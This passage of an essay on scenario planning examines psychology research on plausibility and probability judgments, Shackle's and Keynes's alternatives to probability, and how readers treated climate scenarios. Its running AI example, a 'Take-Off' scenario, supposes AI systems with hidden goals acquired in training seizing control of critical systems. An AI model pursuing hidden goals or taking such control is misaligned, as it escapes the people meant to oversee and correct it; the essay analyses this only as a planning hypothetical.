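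Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people understand "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because finding no significant difference does not prove that the two words have the same effect. With about 88 people in each group, an experiment would usually miss a true effect of 0.2. "Plausible" gave wider ranges than "probable" in two of the four columns and narrower ones in the other two. The results are consistent with "plausible" having a small effect or none. For house prices, at least, any such effect is clearly smaller than that of "surprising".

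The participants also had an easier task than people using the standard method, intuitive logics, who must name two extreme but plausible outcomes. The participants only had to give "a plausible high value". Someone who considers any price up to £500,000 plausible could follow that instruction by answering £320,000. So the experiment may have measured typical plausible values rather than the limits of what people find plausible, which are what workshops use.

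At the end, the participants said how well eleven descriptions fitted the word they had worked with, and Derbyshire and colleagues looked at which descriptions tended to go together. In the "surprising" group, the descriptions of plausible and probable outcomes formed a single cluster, which supports their conclusion. In the "plausible" group, "has happened many times before" went with "likely to happen", while coherent causes and a compelling story formed a separate cluster. "Compatible with your prior knowledge and experience", which repeats the first premise almost word for word, did not clearly belong to any cluster in this group. In the "probable" group, precedent and coherent causes went together. Because the clusters differed between groups, they are weak evidence either way, but they give little support to the idea that plausibility means only precedent.

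Derbyshire and colleagues recommend that planners ask for surprising outcomes in the fourth stage. This takes little effort and would probably produce wider ranges. The experiment does not show that wider ranges are better, because it did not test their accuracy or their effect on any decision.

The new prompt would also miss some kinds of surprise. Participants received a quantity and its current value, and they only had to move further from that value. Similarly, a group that asks for a surprising level of AI-related job losses may get a larger number, but it will not necessarily think of AI systems with hidden goals, because that requires a new driving force rather than a more extreme value of an existing one.

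### Unwelcome futures

People may also find a scenario implausible because they don't want it to happen. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked students to describe how they would complete an assignment due in the next three weeks. Some wrote a realistic scenario, some a best case and some a worst case. They then rated the plausibility of their own scenarios from 0 to 10, giving the realistic ones 8.6, the best cases 7.4 and the worst cases 4.2.

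The students then predicted when they would really finish. Those who had just described everything that could go wrong made predictions about as optimistic as everyone else's. In the end, 67 per cent of the students finished later than they had predicted. None had expected to miss the deadline, but 20 per cent did.

Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for this. Most students have presumably finished something late before, so the possibility of a delay was familiar to them, yet they set it aside. In another experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people to predict when someone else would finish, and the pessimistic scenarios did influence those predictions. This suggests a motive, because people like to believe that their own work will go well and have less reason to believe it of a stranger's. A further experiment varied plausibility and optimism separately, and plausibility changed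 the influence of optimistic scenarios but not of pessimistic ones.

The students had some reason to doubt their worst cases. Independent raters also found these the least plausible, though by a smaller margin than the students did. The worst cases implied finishing dates that were too late by about as much as the best cases' dates were too early. The students' mistake was to give the worst cases no weight.

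If the same motive affects AI scenarios, the people responsible for a policy are poor judges of scenarios in which it fails. A ministry that has promised growth from AI, or a company that builds the systems, may too easily dismiss Take-Off as implausible. If the company hopes for very fast progress, it may also overrate scenarios in which AI transforms the economy and all goes well. An outsider with no stake might judge both kinds of scenario better. These are guesses from research on homework, but they would be easy to test by giving the same scenarios to people with different interests in the outcome.

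### Stories that people have heard before

Some extreme worlds are familiar, which may make them seem more credible than the evidence warrants. The psychologist John Carroll reported an early example in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Afterwards, people tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win, even though they had learned nothing new about the campaign. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite later research by Koehler that similarly found that people who imagine or explain an event become more convinced it will happen.

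Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to.

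So asking a group to imagine Take-Off could make it more credible or less. A member who thinks of robots from films will find it easy to picture, while one who tries to picture goals that a system acquired by accident in training may give up and become more sceptical. These reactions have little to do with which picture better describes the risk.

Repetition may affect judgments even when nobody asks people to imagine anything. In *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch asked 210 engineers and marketing staff at a car manufacturer to evaluate ten ideas each, and the staff rated familiar ideas more highly. A laboratory experiment with 283 students, which varied familiarity at random, had the same result. Participants judged whether an idea was good, not whether an event was likely, so the finding does not transfer directly to scenarios. But two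 of the researchers' explanations could apply to both kinds of judgment. People process a familiar idea more easily and may mistake that ease for merit, and people who keep meeting an idea may assume that others approve of it.

In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots wipe out almost all of humanity, and many films have since told similar stories. These stories are not evidence about how modern AI systems behave, but their repetition may make a machine rebellion seem more credible than a future nobody has filmed, such as one in which very capable AI exists but few organisations use it.

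People can become familiar with a future by hearing stories about it, which also weakens the critics' conclusion. The members of the public who told GO-Science that large-scale job losses were inevitable had never seen AI cause any, but they had probably heard the prediction often. If plausibility judgments measured only familiarity, a plausibility test would admit well-known AI scenarios, including extreme ones, and exclude obscure ones. That would still be a bad way to choose scenarios, but it would not be a general bias against transformative AI.

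People who use scenarios in their work also rely on familiarity, though of another kind. Braunreiter (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, found that executives at Swiss utilities often stick to a limited set of energy scenarios, despite the wide variety available. They choose partly by whether they know the publisher and the style of reporting, which is understandable because few executives can check a complicated energy model themselves. As a result, an unusual future from a well-known institution may get more attention than a conventional one from an unknown group.

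A first impression that a scenario is implausible can also be hard to correct. Abendroth and Richter (2021) showed each of 54 students one of two videos about a scientific controversy over spider silk. The videos contained the same facts but supported opposite sides. The students then read a text for each side. The results fitted the hypothesis that readers put more effort into texts they find plausible, and so understand them better. If officials read scenarios in the same way, those who find Take-Off implausible at first will read it less carefully and may miss the explanation that could have changed their minds.

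### From a familiar past to an unfamiliar future

The second premise, that what people know comes from the past, is true but proves little, because people know theories as well as precedents. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a small amount of uranium-235 could make an immensely powerful bomb. Nobody had built such a weapon, but it fitted very well with what the two physicists knew about how uranium nuclei split.

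Extending a trend can also produce unfamiliar scenarios. Someone who projects the growth in computing power used for AI, reasoning as people ordinarily do about savings or populations, may arrive at systems unlike any that exist. The projection may be wrong, but that person need not find the result implausible just because it is new.

Derbyshire and colleagues accept that knowledge can be theoretical, but they answer that surprises come from what people do not know, and may not even know that they do not know. This is a serious problem for a group that has to come up with scenarios, but less so for a group deciding whether to admit a scenario somebody has already written. The Office has published Take-Off, so nobody can leave it out because they never thought of it. Those who reject it must think that the evidence is too weak or the steps don't follow, and they can explain why.

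The third premise is only partly true, because how strange transformative AI seems depends a good deal on which part of the past people have in mind. The industrial revolution is a precedent for the size of the change, though not for its cause or for a transformation within a few years, but planners who think only of the past few decades won't consider it.

Scenario writers often keep to the world they know. Global environmental scenarios, for instance, mostly assume that capitalism and the system of sovereign states will last through the twenty-first century without radical change. That may well be the best single guess, but if nearly every scenario in a set makes it, users cannot see what would happen if it were wrong.

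Familiarity is also evidence of how likely something is. Dropped bottles often smash and hardly ever melt, so people are right to find a story in which one melts less plausible. A planner who ignored familiarity would have to take the simultaneous closure of every AI company as seriously as a slowdown in investment. People who reject unfamiliar scenarios will usually be right, because most strange things never happen.

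A rule can be correct most of the time and still fail when it matters. Suppose a planner rejects 100 scenarios because they seem strange, and two of them come true. The planner was right about 98, but that count doesn't measure the damage done by the other two. So familiarity is a reasonable guide to likelihood, but it isn't enough to decide which scenarios a planner can safely ignore.

Experts on AI have made mistakes in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts about the future of AI, found that its median expert had underestimated progress on a coding benchmark (a standard set of programming tasks for comparing AI systems). The critics would expect this from people who assume that progress will continue at the pace they are used to. GO-Science made the same kind of mistake with the lower end of its capability scale, which had become impossible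 within three years.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made the opposite mistake. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon knew the field's early successes better than almost anyone, and his theory of human thinking made further success seem likely. If anything, his familiarity with AI made a radical break with the past seem more plausible to him.

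These are forecasts rather than judgments of plausibility, and a few cases cannot show which mistake is more common. They do show that knowledge does not always bias people towards an uneventful future. To find out how often groups exclude what later happens, researchers would have to compare many old scenario sets with the outcomes. The Tyndall Centre (2026) has made this kind of comparison for more than 80 UK energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009. The GO-Science scenarios run to 2030, so it is too early to do the same for them.

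### Whether a workshop does better

Defenders of intuitive logics can object that the 264 people in the study answered questions online for £3 each, which is very different from taking part in a workshop. A real exercise may last several days, and its participants usually know the subject and argue with one another. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a proper experiment would need several hundred motivated and knowledgeable people, in comparable teams, all working on the same problem for days. Nobody is likely to pay for that, so researchers have to test parts of the method separately.

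The reply is fair but limited. The experiment shows how individuals respond to a word, and individuals do bring their own estimates to a workshop, but it doesn't show what the group will do with those estimates. The experiment's participants also had ordinary knowledge of pandemics and house prices, which is probably closer to expert knowledge than ordinary knowledge of AI would be.

Discussion could improve a group's judgment. In *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, Eidinow and Ramirez describe how people build plausibility in conversation. One person tells a story, another doubts that it could happen, and the first revises it to meet the objection until both accept it. They then try the new version on a third person. If the objections are about causes, this is close to what Connell asked her students to do, except that another person is there to check the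 answers.

But a storyteller can satisfy a doubter in two ways. Suppose an economist objects that AI could not replace half of all office workers by 2030, because firms change too slowly. The storyteller could add a mechanism, such as new firms that use AI from the start and take customers from the old ones, or could reduce the half to a tenth. Either change may satisfy the economist, but the second makes the scenario milder and leaves everyone's assumptions as they were. Eidinow and Ramirez also hold that shared cultural frames shape what people find plausible, which is another reason to bring in outsiders.

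Facilitators could partly address this problem by recording the revisions. If most revisions make the outcome less extreme and few add a cause, the group is probably moving its scenarios towards what it already expects. Facilitators could also ask the group to write a short causal explanation for every extreme outcome before anyone may reject it, and then ask the doubters which step fails. Some outcomes will still turn out implausible, but the group will have written down why, as it does in the backwards logic method.

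## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

A causal explanation can lead readers to accept an extreme outcome, but each step in it might not happen. Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The probability of the whole story is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Readers who check one step at a time will find each step very likely, and they may not notice that the whole story will probably not come true.

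The main argument for putting numbers on scenarios is that estimating the probability of a whole story gives people a chance to notice how much it assumes. If they ask only whether the story is plausible, each added detail may convince them further.

### Why detail persuades

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The probability of A and B together is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. No probability exceeds 1, so A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. People who judge otherwise commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

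The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested forecasters for this error in a study published in 1983. The participants were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the suspension with the invasion. On a similar pair of questions, the averages were 0.22 per cent for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption and 0.36 per cent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

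No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each group saw only one version. The first group's estimate may have been too low because few of its members thought of Poland. Even then, the estimates would be inconsistent, but the story would have helped by reminding people of a cause they had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

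A cause seems to persuade people most when it is reasonable but not obvious. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict, but 50 per cent did when the finding added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Hidden goals that AI systems acquire by accident in training could have the same effect in Take-Off. They explain why the systems would take control of anything, and most readers wouldn't have thought of them. But a takeover caused by hidden goals can't be more probable than a takeover with any cause at all.

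The 35 per cent at the start of this section is the probability of one story, and that story's ending could come about in other ways. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in Take-Off and gets a tiny number therefore cannot use it to rule out AI systems gaining control of critical systems.

The same arithmetic applies to stories of success. If a safety plan has ten steps that each work 90 per cent of the time, it fails 65 per cent of the time. A scenario in which the plan works is easy to write, but the plan's failures are spread over ten different stories that each look far-fetched. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by scenarios will therefore favour the story in which the plan succeeds.

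The wording of a question can greatly affect how well people judge probabilities. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent wrongly gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25 per cent made this error, and only 11 per cent did if they had first estimated how many of the men were over 55. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stronger claim that asking in this way can make such biases disappear. A facilitator could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI systems outperform experts, and then in how many of those they also have hidden goals. This might work less well than it did for the survey, because 100 futures are harder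 to picture than 100 men.

### Scenarios and confidence

Defenders of scenarios can reply that people are usually too sure of their forecasts, and that vivid alternatives make them less sure. In two experiments in *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast quantities such as a profit margin or market share and put a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios.

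Schoemaker suggests that scenarios help by using one bias to counteract another. Each detailed story seems more probable than it is, which offsets readers' excessive confidence in a single forecast. For example, someone might give each of four incompatible scenarios a 40 per cent chance. Those figures can't all be right, because they add up to 160 per cent, but a person who takes four futures that seriously probably won't plan for only one. If scenarios work this way, making people correct their percentages could undo some of the benefit.

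But the evidence for the benefit is weak. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that Schoemaker's study had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 study had one and found the opposite: psychology students who used scenarios became more confident in fifty-year forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate. Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that confidence rose in the studies where researchers supplied the scenarios and fell in those where people wrote their own. If that pattern holds, officials who only read the Office's five scenarios might become more certain. Newby-Clark and colleagues also list Schoemaker's study among those in which extra scenarios had no effect on accuracy.

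Phadnis and colleagues studied experts who were advising American transport agencies on investments such as highways, railways and ports. The experts gave their advice, and their confidence in it, before and after a one-day workshop. At one port, 69 per cent of the judgments changed in some way, but average confidence barely rose, from 0.811 to 0.814. After working with a single scenario, experts judged investments more favourably if they did well in it and less favourably if they did badly.

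The researchers had assigned the experts to scenarios at random, balancing the types of organisation they came from, so an expert's opinion of a railway line depended partly on chance. These workshops had no control group either, but the result gives planners a practical reason to want probabilities. If a morning with one scenario can change an expert's advice, the expert should have some idea of how much weight to give it. But the experts also preferred more flexible ways of investing once they had used several scenarios, and they got that benefit without probabilities.

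Readers often take a scenario for a forecast whatever its writers intended, as happened with climate scenarios and with AI 2027, a detailed story of very fast AI progress. One way to prevent this is to choose scenarios of roughly equal probability, which *Scenario planning* says some guidelines advise. Under this rule, scenarios with chances of 25, 35 and 40 per cent can appear together, but scenarios with chances of 1, 10 and 89 per cent cannot. Readers who give every scenario the same weight then won't be far wrong. But planners have to estimate probabilities before they can follow the rule, and anyone who gives Take-Off a 1 per cent chance would have to leave it out.

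### The outcomes nobody has listed

The case against numbers starts from a basic rule of probability. If h₁, h₂, …, hₙ are outcomes of which exactly one must happen, then

P(h₁) + P(h₂) + … + P(hₙ) = 1.

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle thought probability was unsuitable for an open future because the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 100 per cent. Derbyshire (2016), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, revives his argument. Suppose a department defines three exclusive outcomes for 2030, on the pattern of Slow Burn, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Somebody then thinks of a fourth, in which very capable AI exists but few organisations use it, and the group gives it 10 per cent. The first three must now share 90 per cent, so they fall proportionally to 45, 27 and 18, even though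 nobody has learned anything about them. Shackle objected that thinking of a new possibility doesn't make the old ones any less possible.

A forecaster can answer that the original figures were mistaken because they left no room for other scenarios, and that correcting them is no more objectionable than correcting any other error. But if a group can always think of another scenario, this answer implies that its figures are always too high by an unknown amount, and the group will find out how much only when it thinks of the next one.

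Shackle separately contrasted repeatable trials with a *crucial decision*, which changes the circumstances in which it is made. We know that a fair coin lands heads half the time because we can toss it repeatedly under much the same conditions. But a government that bans the most powerful AI systems changes what companies build and where they build it. It can't return to the start to see what a licence would have done, so there is no series of trials from which to calculate a frequency.

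The argument that a one-off event cannot have a probability works only against people who define probability as a frequency. Many statisticians and economists treat it as a person's degree of belief, measured by the bets that person would accept. On that view, it makes sense to give a 20 per cent chance to something that can happen only once. So the lack of repetition is only a reason to distrust the number, and the incomplete list of scenarios is a more serious problem.

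Shell's planners also found that probabilities made participants lose interest in futures that looked unlikely but could do great damage, according to a former Shell chief economist whom Derbyshire cites. Participants might have stayed more interested in these futures if they had worked through every scenario before estimating the probabilities.

### Everything else

The usual reply to the incomplete list is to add an entry for whatever is not on it. The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed this in 1981, in a paper that defined risk as a set of scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences. The list then always adds up to 1:

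P(h₁) + … + P(hₙ) + P(everything else) = 1.

Shackle called this sort of reply an "insidious fallacy". He thought that anyone who adds such an entry only admits that the list is incomplete. Derbyshire adds that the group must still revise its earlier probabilities when a new world emerges from the remainder.

When the group adds a scenario, it has to cut its earlier probabilities only if it reserved too little for scenarios it had not listed. Suppose it had reserved 20 per cent. If it then thinks of a world in which AI is capable but few organisations use it, it can give that scenario 10 per cent, keep 10 per cent in reserve and leave the other figures unchanged.

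A harder problem is that a planner doesn't know how a policy would perform in worlds nobody has described. For the department choosing between retraining and a shutdown team, the team came out ahead by 2.0 with Slow Burn at 95 per cent and Take-Off at 5 per cent. If the department sets aside 20 per cent for unlisted worlds and reduces the other two in proportion, to 76 and 4 per cent, the team's lead from the listed worlds falls to 0.04 × (50 − 10) = 1.6. The unlisted worlds add 0.20 times the average difference between the programmes in those worlds, which nobody knows.

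The department can still work out that retraining would be the better choice only if it beat the team by more than 1.6 / 0.20 = 8 on average across the unlisted worlds. Retraining is never better in the listed worlds, so an average advantage of 8 would be surprising, though not impossible. A catch-all entry therefore shows how wrong the list would have to be to change the choice, but it doesn't give the department an answer.

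Another reply is to give probabilities to classes of worlds instead of single stories. "By the end of 2030, AI systems will outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks" is either true or false, so the two classes cover every future, including those that nobody has imagined. Suppose a group gives 30 per cent to "true", and somebody then thinks of a world where AI is this capable but few organisations use it. That world already belongs to the "true" class, so no figure has to change. Classes also contain fewer details than stories, which leaves less room for the conjunction fallacy.

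A forecaster might hesitate to say that this settles the matter, because the group may now realise that it had underrated the class. The Istanbul forecasters may have made that mistake about the suspension of diplomatic relations.

 That would be a sound reason to revise the figure, since the group has learned of a new way for the outcome to happen.

The drawback of classes is that a policy can do well in one part of a class and badly in another. The shutdown team is valuable if highly capable systems have hidden goals, and much less so if they don't. The department could split the class with a second yes-or-no question, and the four resulting classes would still cover every future. But *k* such questions give 2ᵏ classes, so five questions require 32 probabilities, and each class becomes nearly as detailed as a story. It makes sense to split a class only where the policies being considered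 would perform differently.

### Potential surprise

Shackle wanted to replace probability altogether. In his theory, people ask how surprised they would be if an outcome happened while they still saw the world as they do now. Let y(*s*) be the potential surprise of world *s*, from 0 for a world that seems perfectly possible to 1 for one that seems impossible. These values don't have to add up to a fixed total. A group that gives Slow Burn 0 and Take-Off 0.6 can later add a third world, in which AI is capable but few organisations use it, and give it 0.3 without changing the first two values.

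To choose between policies, Shackle looked for the outcomes that most hold a person's attention. A large gain attracts attention and surprise reduces it. For each policy *a*, the person finds the world that maximises

φ(g(*a*, *s*), y(*s*)),

where g is the gain and φ rises with the gain and falls with surprise. The person then does the same for losses, and compares the policies by these two *focus outcomes*. Shackle left the form of φ open. The example below ignores losses and uses g × (1 − y), with invented gains.

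| World | Surprise | Retraining: gain | Retraining: attention | Team: gain | Team: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capable AI that few use | 0.3 | 2 | 1.4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Take-Off | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 20 |

Take-Off is the focus for both programmes, and the team wins easily. But if the department uses g × (1 − y)⁴, attention to the team's gain in Take-Off drops from 20 to about 1.3. Slow Burn then becomes the focus for both programmes, and the programmes tie. Both formulas fit Shackle's description, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Probabilities can be just as hard to estimate, but a group that has them at least knows how to use them in an average.

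A department that has to divide a budget could treat every possible split as a separate policy, but it would judge each one only by its focus outcomes. In the table, retraining's gain in Slow Burn could rise from 2 to 3.9 without affecting the comparison, which is strange because Slow Burn is the world the group finds least surprising.

Potential surprise also can't show that the ten-step story is unlikely, because it treats a story as only as surprising as its most surprising step. If each of the ten steps seems perfectly possible, the whole story has no potential surprise. So Shackle's measure suits the early stages of planning, when a group is deciding which scenarios to think about and doesn't want each new idea to count against the others.

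### Evidential weight

Keynes kept probability but thought that it left something out. He wrote

P(h/e) = *x*,

where *x* is the degree of belief in hypothesis *h* that the evidence *e* justifies. In most cases, he thought, *x* has no exact numerical value. He then asked how much evidence there was, and called this its weight. If *e*₁ is a further piece of relevant evidence,

EW(h/e&e₁) > EW(h/e),

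whether the new evidence makes the hypothesis more probable or less.

In a standard example, a woman is asked to bet on two tennis matches. She knows a great deal about both players in the first and expects it to be very close, but she knows nothing about the players in the second. She might give each player a 50 per cent chance in both matches, but she has far more evidence for that probability in the first, and many people would bet only on that one.

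In their paper on Keynes, Derbyshire and colleagues use a second reading of weight, as the completeness of the relevant evidence. It can be pictured as K / (K + I), where K is relevant knowledge and I is relevant ignorance. Suppose a group judging how capable AI will be in 2030 starts with K = 6 and I = 4, a weight of 0.6. A new study fills one of the gaps, so K rises to 7, I falls to 3, and the weight rises to 0.7. Then the group realises it has overlooked how far AI systems might speed up AI research. This adds 4 to I, and the weight falls to 7/14, or 0.5. The group has learned something, but the weight falls because the group now knows its evidence is less complete than it had thought. The numbers are only for illustration, since Derbyshire and colleagues expect planners to make rough comparisons.

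They apply weight to driving forces when a group using intuitive logics picks two uncertain factors for its matrix. For each factor, the group assesses which evidence is conclusive, which is incomplete, and how much room there is for driving forces that nobody has imagined yet. It then chooses the factors with the least complete evidence. A group studying AI might find that it knows a fair amount about the supply of computing power up to 2030 but very little about whether advanced systems will acquire goals of their own. It would then build its scenarios around the question of goals.

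Keynes observed that people tend to rely on facts they feel confident about and so project the present into the future. Choosing the factors with the lowest weight is meant to counter that habit. This is a good use of the idea, but it doesn't help much with a budget, because the department can't tell from a low weight whether hidden goals are likely or how much to spend on a shutdown team. A low weight may be a reason to spend some money on research and keep the rest uncommitted. Keynes found it "highly perplexing" whether people should prefer an option because they know more about it.

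### How far AI forecasts diverge

A department that decides to use probabilities still has to get them from somewhere. In their review from early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found the following spread:

| Source | When |
|---|---|
| Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies | Within one to four years |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | Central estimates in the 2030s |
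| Large survey of AI researchers | Median of 2047 |

Some of this disagreement comes from definitions, since the survey set a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI. But Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

The estimates also change quickly. In a single year, the survey's median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, and wording alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues take some comfort in surveys, markets and models all having moved towards earlier dates. This agreement strengthens the evidence, but probably less than agreement between independent estimates would, because the people behind them read the same news and one another's work.

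These dates do not give the probability of any scenario. A median of 2047 means that the typical respondent puts half the probability before that year, and some of that half may fall before 2030. Take-Off requires capable systems that also have hidden goals and gain significant control, so it must be less probable than the capability alone. Two people who agree on the date of AGI could still give Take-Off very different probabilities.

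The spread makes a single figure for Take-Off hard to defend, but figures are still useful. If one adviser says 5 per cent and another says 50, the department should fund the shutdown team either way, given the benefits assumed earlier. In the version of the example where the team does slightly worse in Slow Burn, an adviser who says 1 per cent would oppose the funding. The department can therefore work with a range, and needs to settle the disagreement only if figures within that range lead to different choices.

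### Linking scenarios to forecasts

Several writers think that planners don't have to choose between the two approaches. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, trace the history of both words and tentatively propose that the field replace its either/or positions with a richer set of combinations. One combination, which Derbyshire attributes to Stephen Millett, is to build plausible scenarios first and then attach subjective probabilities to them. This would avoid Shell's problem of participants losing interest too early, though the list of scenarios would still be incomplete.

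In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021; first published 2020) propose a closer link between scenarios and forecasts. They would leave the distant scenarios as they are and write a cluster of short-term questions for each. The answers would indicate which future is emerging. Each question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, they suggest asking whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023. Forecasters assign probabilities to the questions and update them, so planners can get a warning before the events in question happen.

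The horizon is deliberately short because Scoblic and Tetlock think that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) is more cautious about that limit. It notes that Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found them less accurate the further ahead they looked, but had no data directly showing whether forecasts beyond three or five years are futile.

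The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has tried a simpler version. In its *Future Indices*, researchers choose measurable quantities that bear on a large question, such as tensions between the United States and China, and combine the forecasts for them. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their slower scenarios if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks by themselves or automate more than half of AI research.

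How much should such an event change a planner's mind? Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027 if the world is heading for Take-Off, and a 10 per cent chance if it is heading for Slow Burn. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (0.60 / 0.10).

A planner who gives Take-Off a 5 per cent probability starts with odds of 1 to 19. If the event happens, the odds become 6 to 19, or a probability of 24 per cent. A planner who refuses to give a starting probability can still say that the event favours Take-Off over Slow Burn by a factor of six, but can't say how likely Take-Off has become.

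The calculation assumes that the world is heading for one of these two scenarios, so the problem of an incomplete list applies here too. But a cluster of questions can help expose a gap in the list. Suppose the capability questions turn out as they would on the way to Take-Off, while the adoption questions turn out as they would in Slow Burn. Neither scenario fits both results, so the planners would have good reason to write a new one about very capable AI that few organisations use, a combination the Office's 2026 set left out.

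## How readers treated climate scenarios and AI 2027

Readers may assign probabilities to scenarios even when the planners who wrote them did not. Someone who has to build a sea wall or write a law needs some idea of which future to expect, and may take it from the scenarios. Climate researchers have argued about this for 25 years, and AI 2027 ran into a similar problem within months.

### Forty scenarios without likelihoods

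In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the twenty-first century. Six modelling teams developed them from four storylines. The IPCC called them all "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

In May 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is (*What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider 2001). Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

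A later IPCC report (2007) explains the reasoning on each side. Schneider's side expected decision-makers to assign probabilities anyway, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases. Grübler and Nakićenović's side regarded climate change as a case of deep uncertainty, in which even experts' probabilities might misrepresent what is known.

Both sides could be right, since readers can want a number even if it is misleading. But Schneider's side also predicted how people would behave, and the prediction soon came true. In *Science* on 20 July 2001, climate researchers who needed a probability range for future warming noted that the IPCC had given no likelihoods. They assumed that 35 of its emissions scenarios were equally likely.

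The probabilities that equal weighting produces depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC divided its four families of scenarios into six groups, three of which belong to a family called A1. Weighting the six groups equally gives A1 a 50 per cent chance, while weighting the four families equally gives it 25 per cent. The chance of A1's most fossil-intensive group falls from about 17 per cent to about 8. A reader told that the scenarios are "equally valid" still can't tell which weighting to choose, or whether to choose either.

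### How RCP8.5 became business as usual

In the early 2010s, scientists prepared four new pathways for climate models, called representative concentration pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for its radiative forcing in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Radiative forcing measures how far human activity has upset the Earth's energy balance. RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy. In this scenario, annual carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold by 2100.

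RCP8.5's developers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, point out that nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so the percentile did not imply a 10 per cent chance of something worse. If several more teams had published coal-heavy scenarios, the percentile would have changed even though the prospects for coal had not.

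Modellers call a scenario without new climate policy a baseline. There were many baselines, and some had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, one of the middle pathways, but the term is easily confused with "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame the confusion on poor communication between the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Recent history also made the mistake easy. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, global emissions rose by 30 per cent and coal use by nearly 50 per cent in the decade before 2011, and actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s.

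The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) reported that both scientific and popular writers widely described RCP8.5 as the "business-as-usual" scenario. For example, a 2020 article on coral reefs, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, uses that label. Inside Climate News, in *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, explained that the pathway was meant to give policymakers a glimpse of a "business as usual" world.

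A 2021 study of South Korean policy, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, describes RCP8.5 as what happens if current emissions continue, but emissions triple in that scenario. The study predicts the effect of policy by comparing damage under RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. If a country would not have followed RCP8.5 even without the policy, this comparison overstates how much damage the policy prevents.

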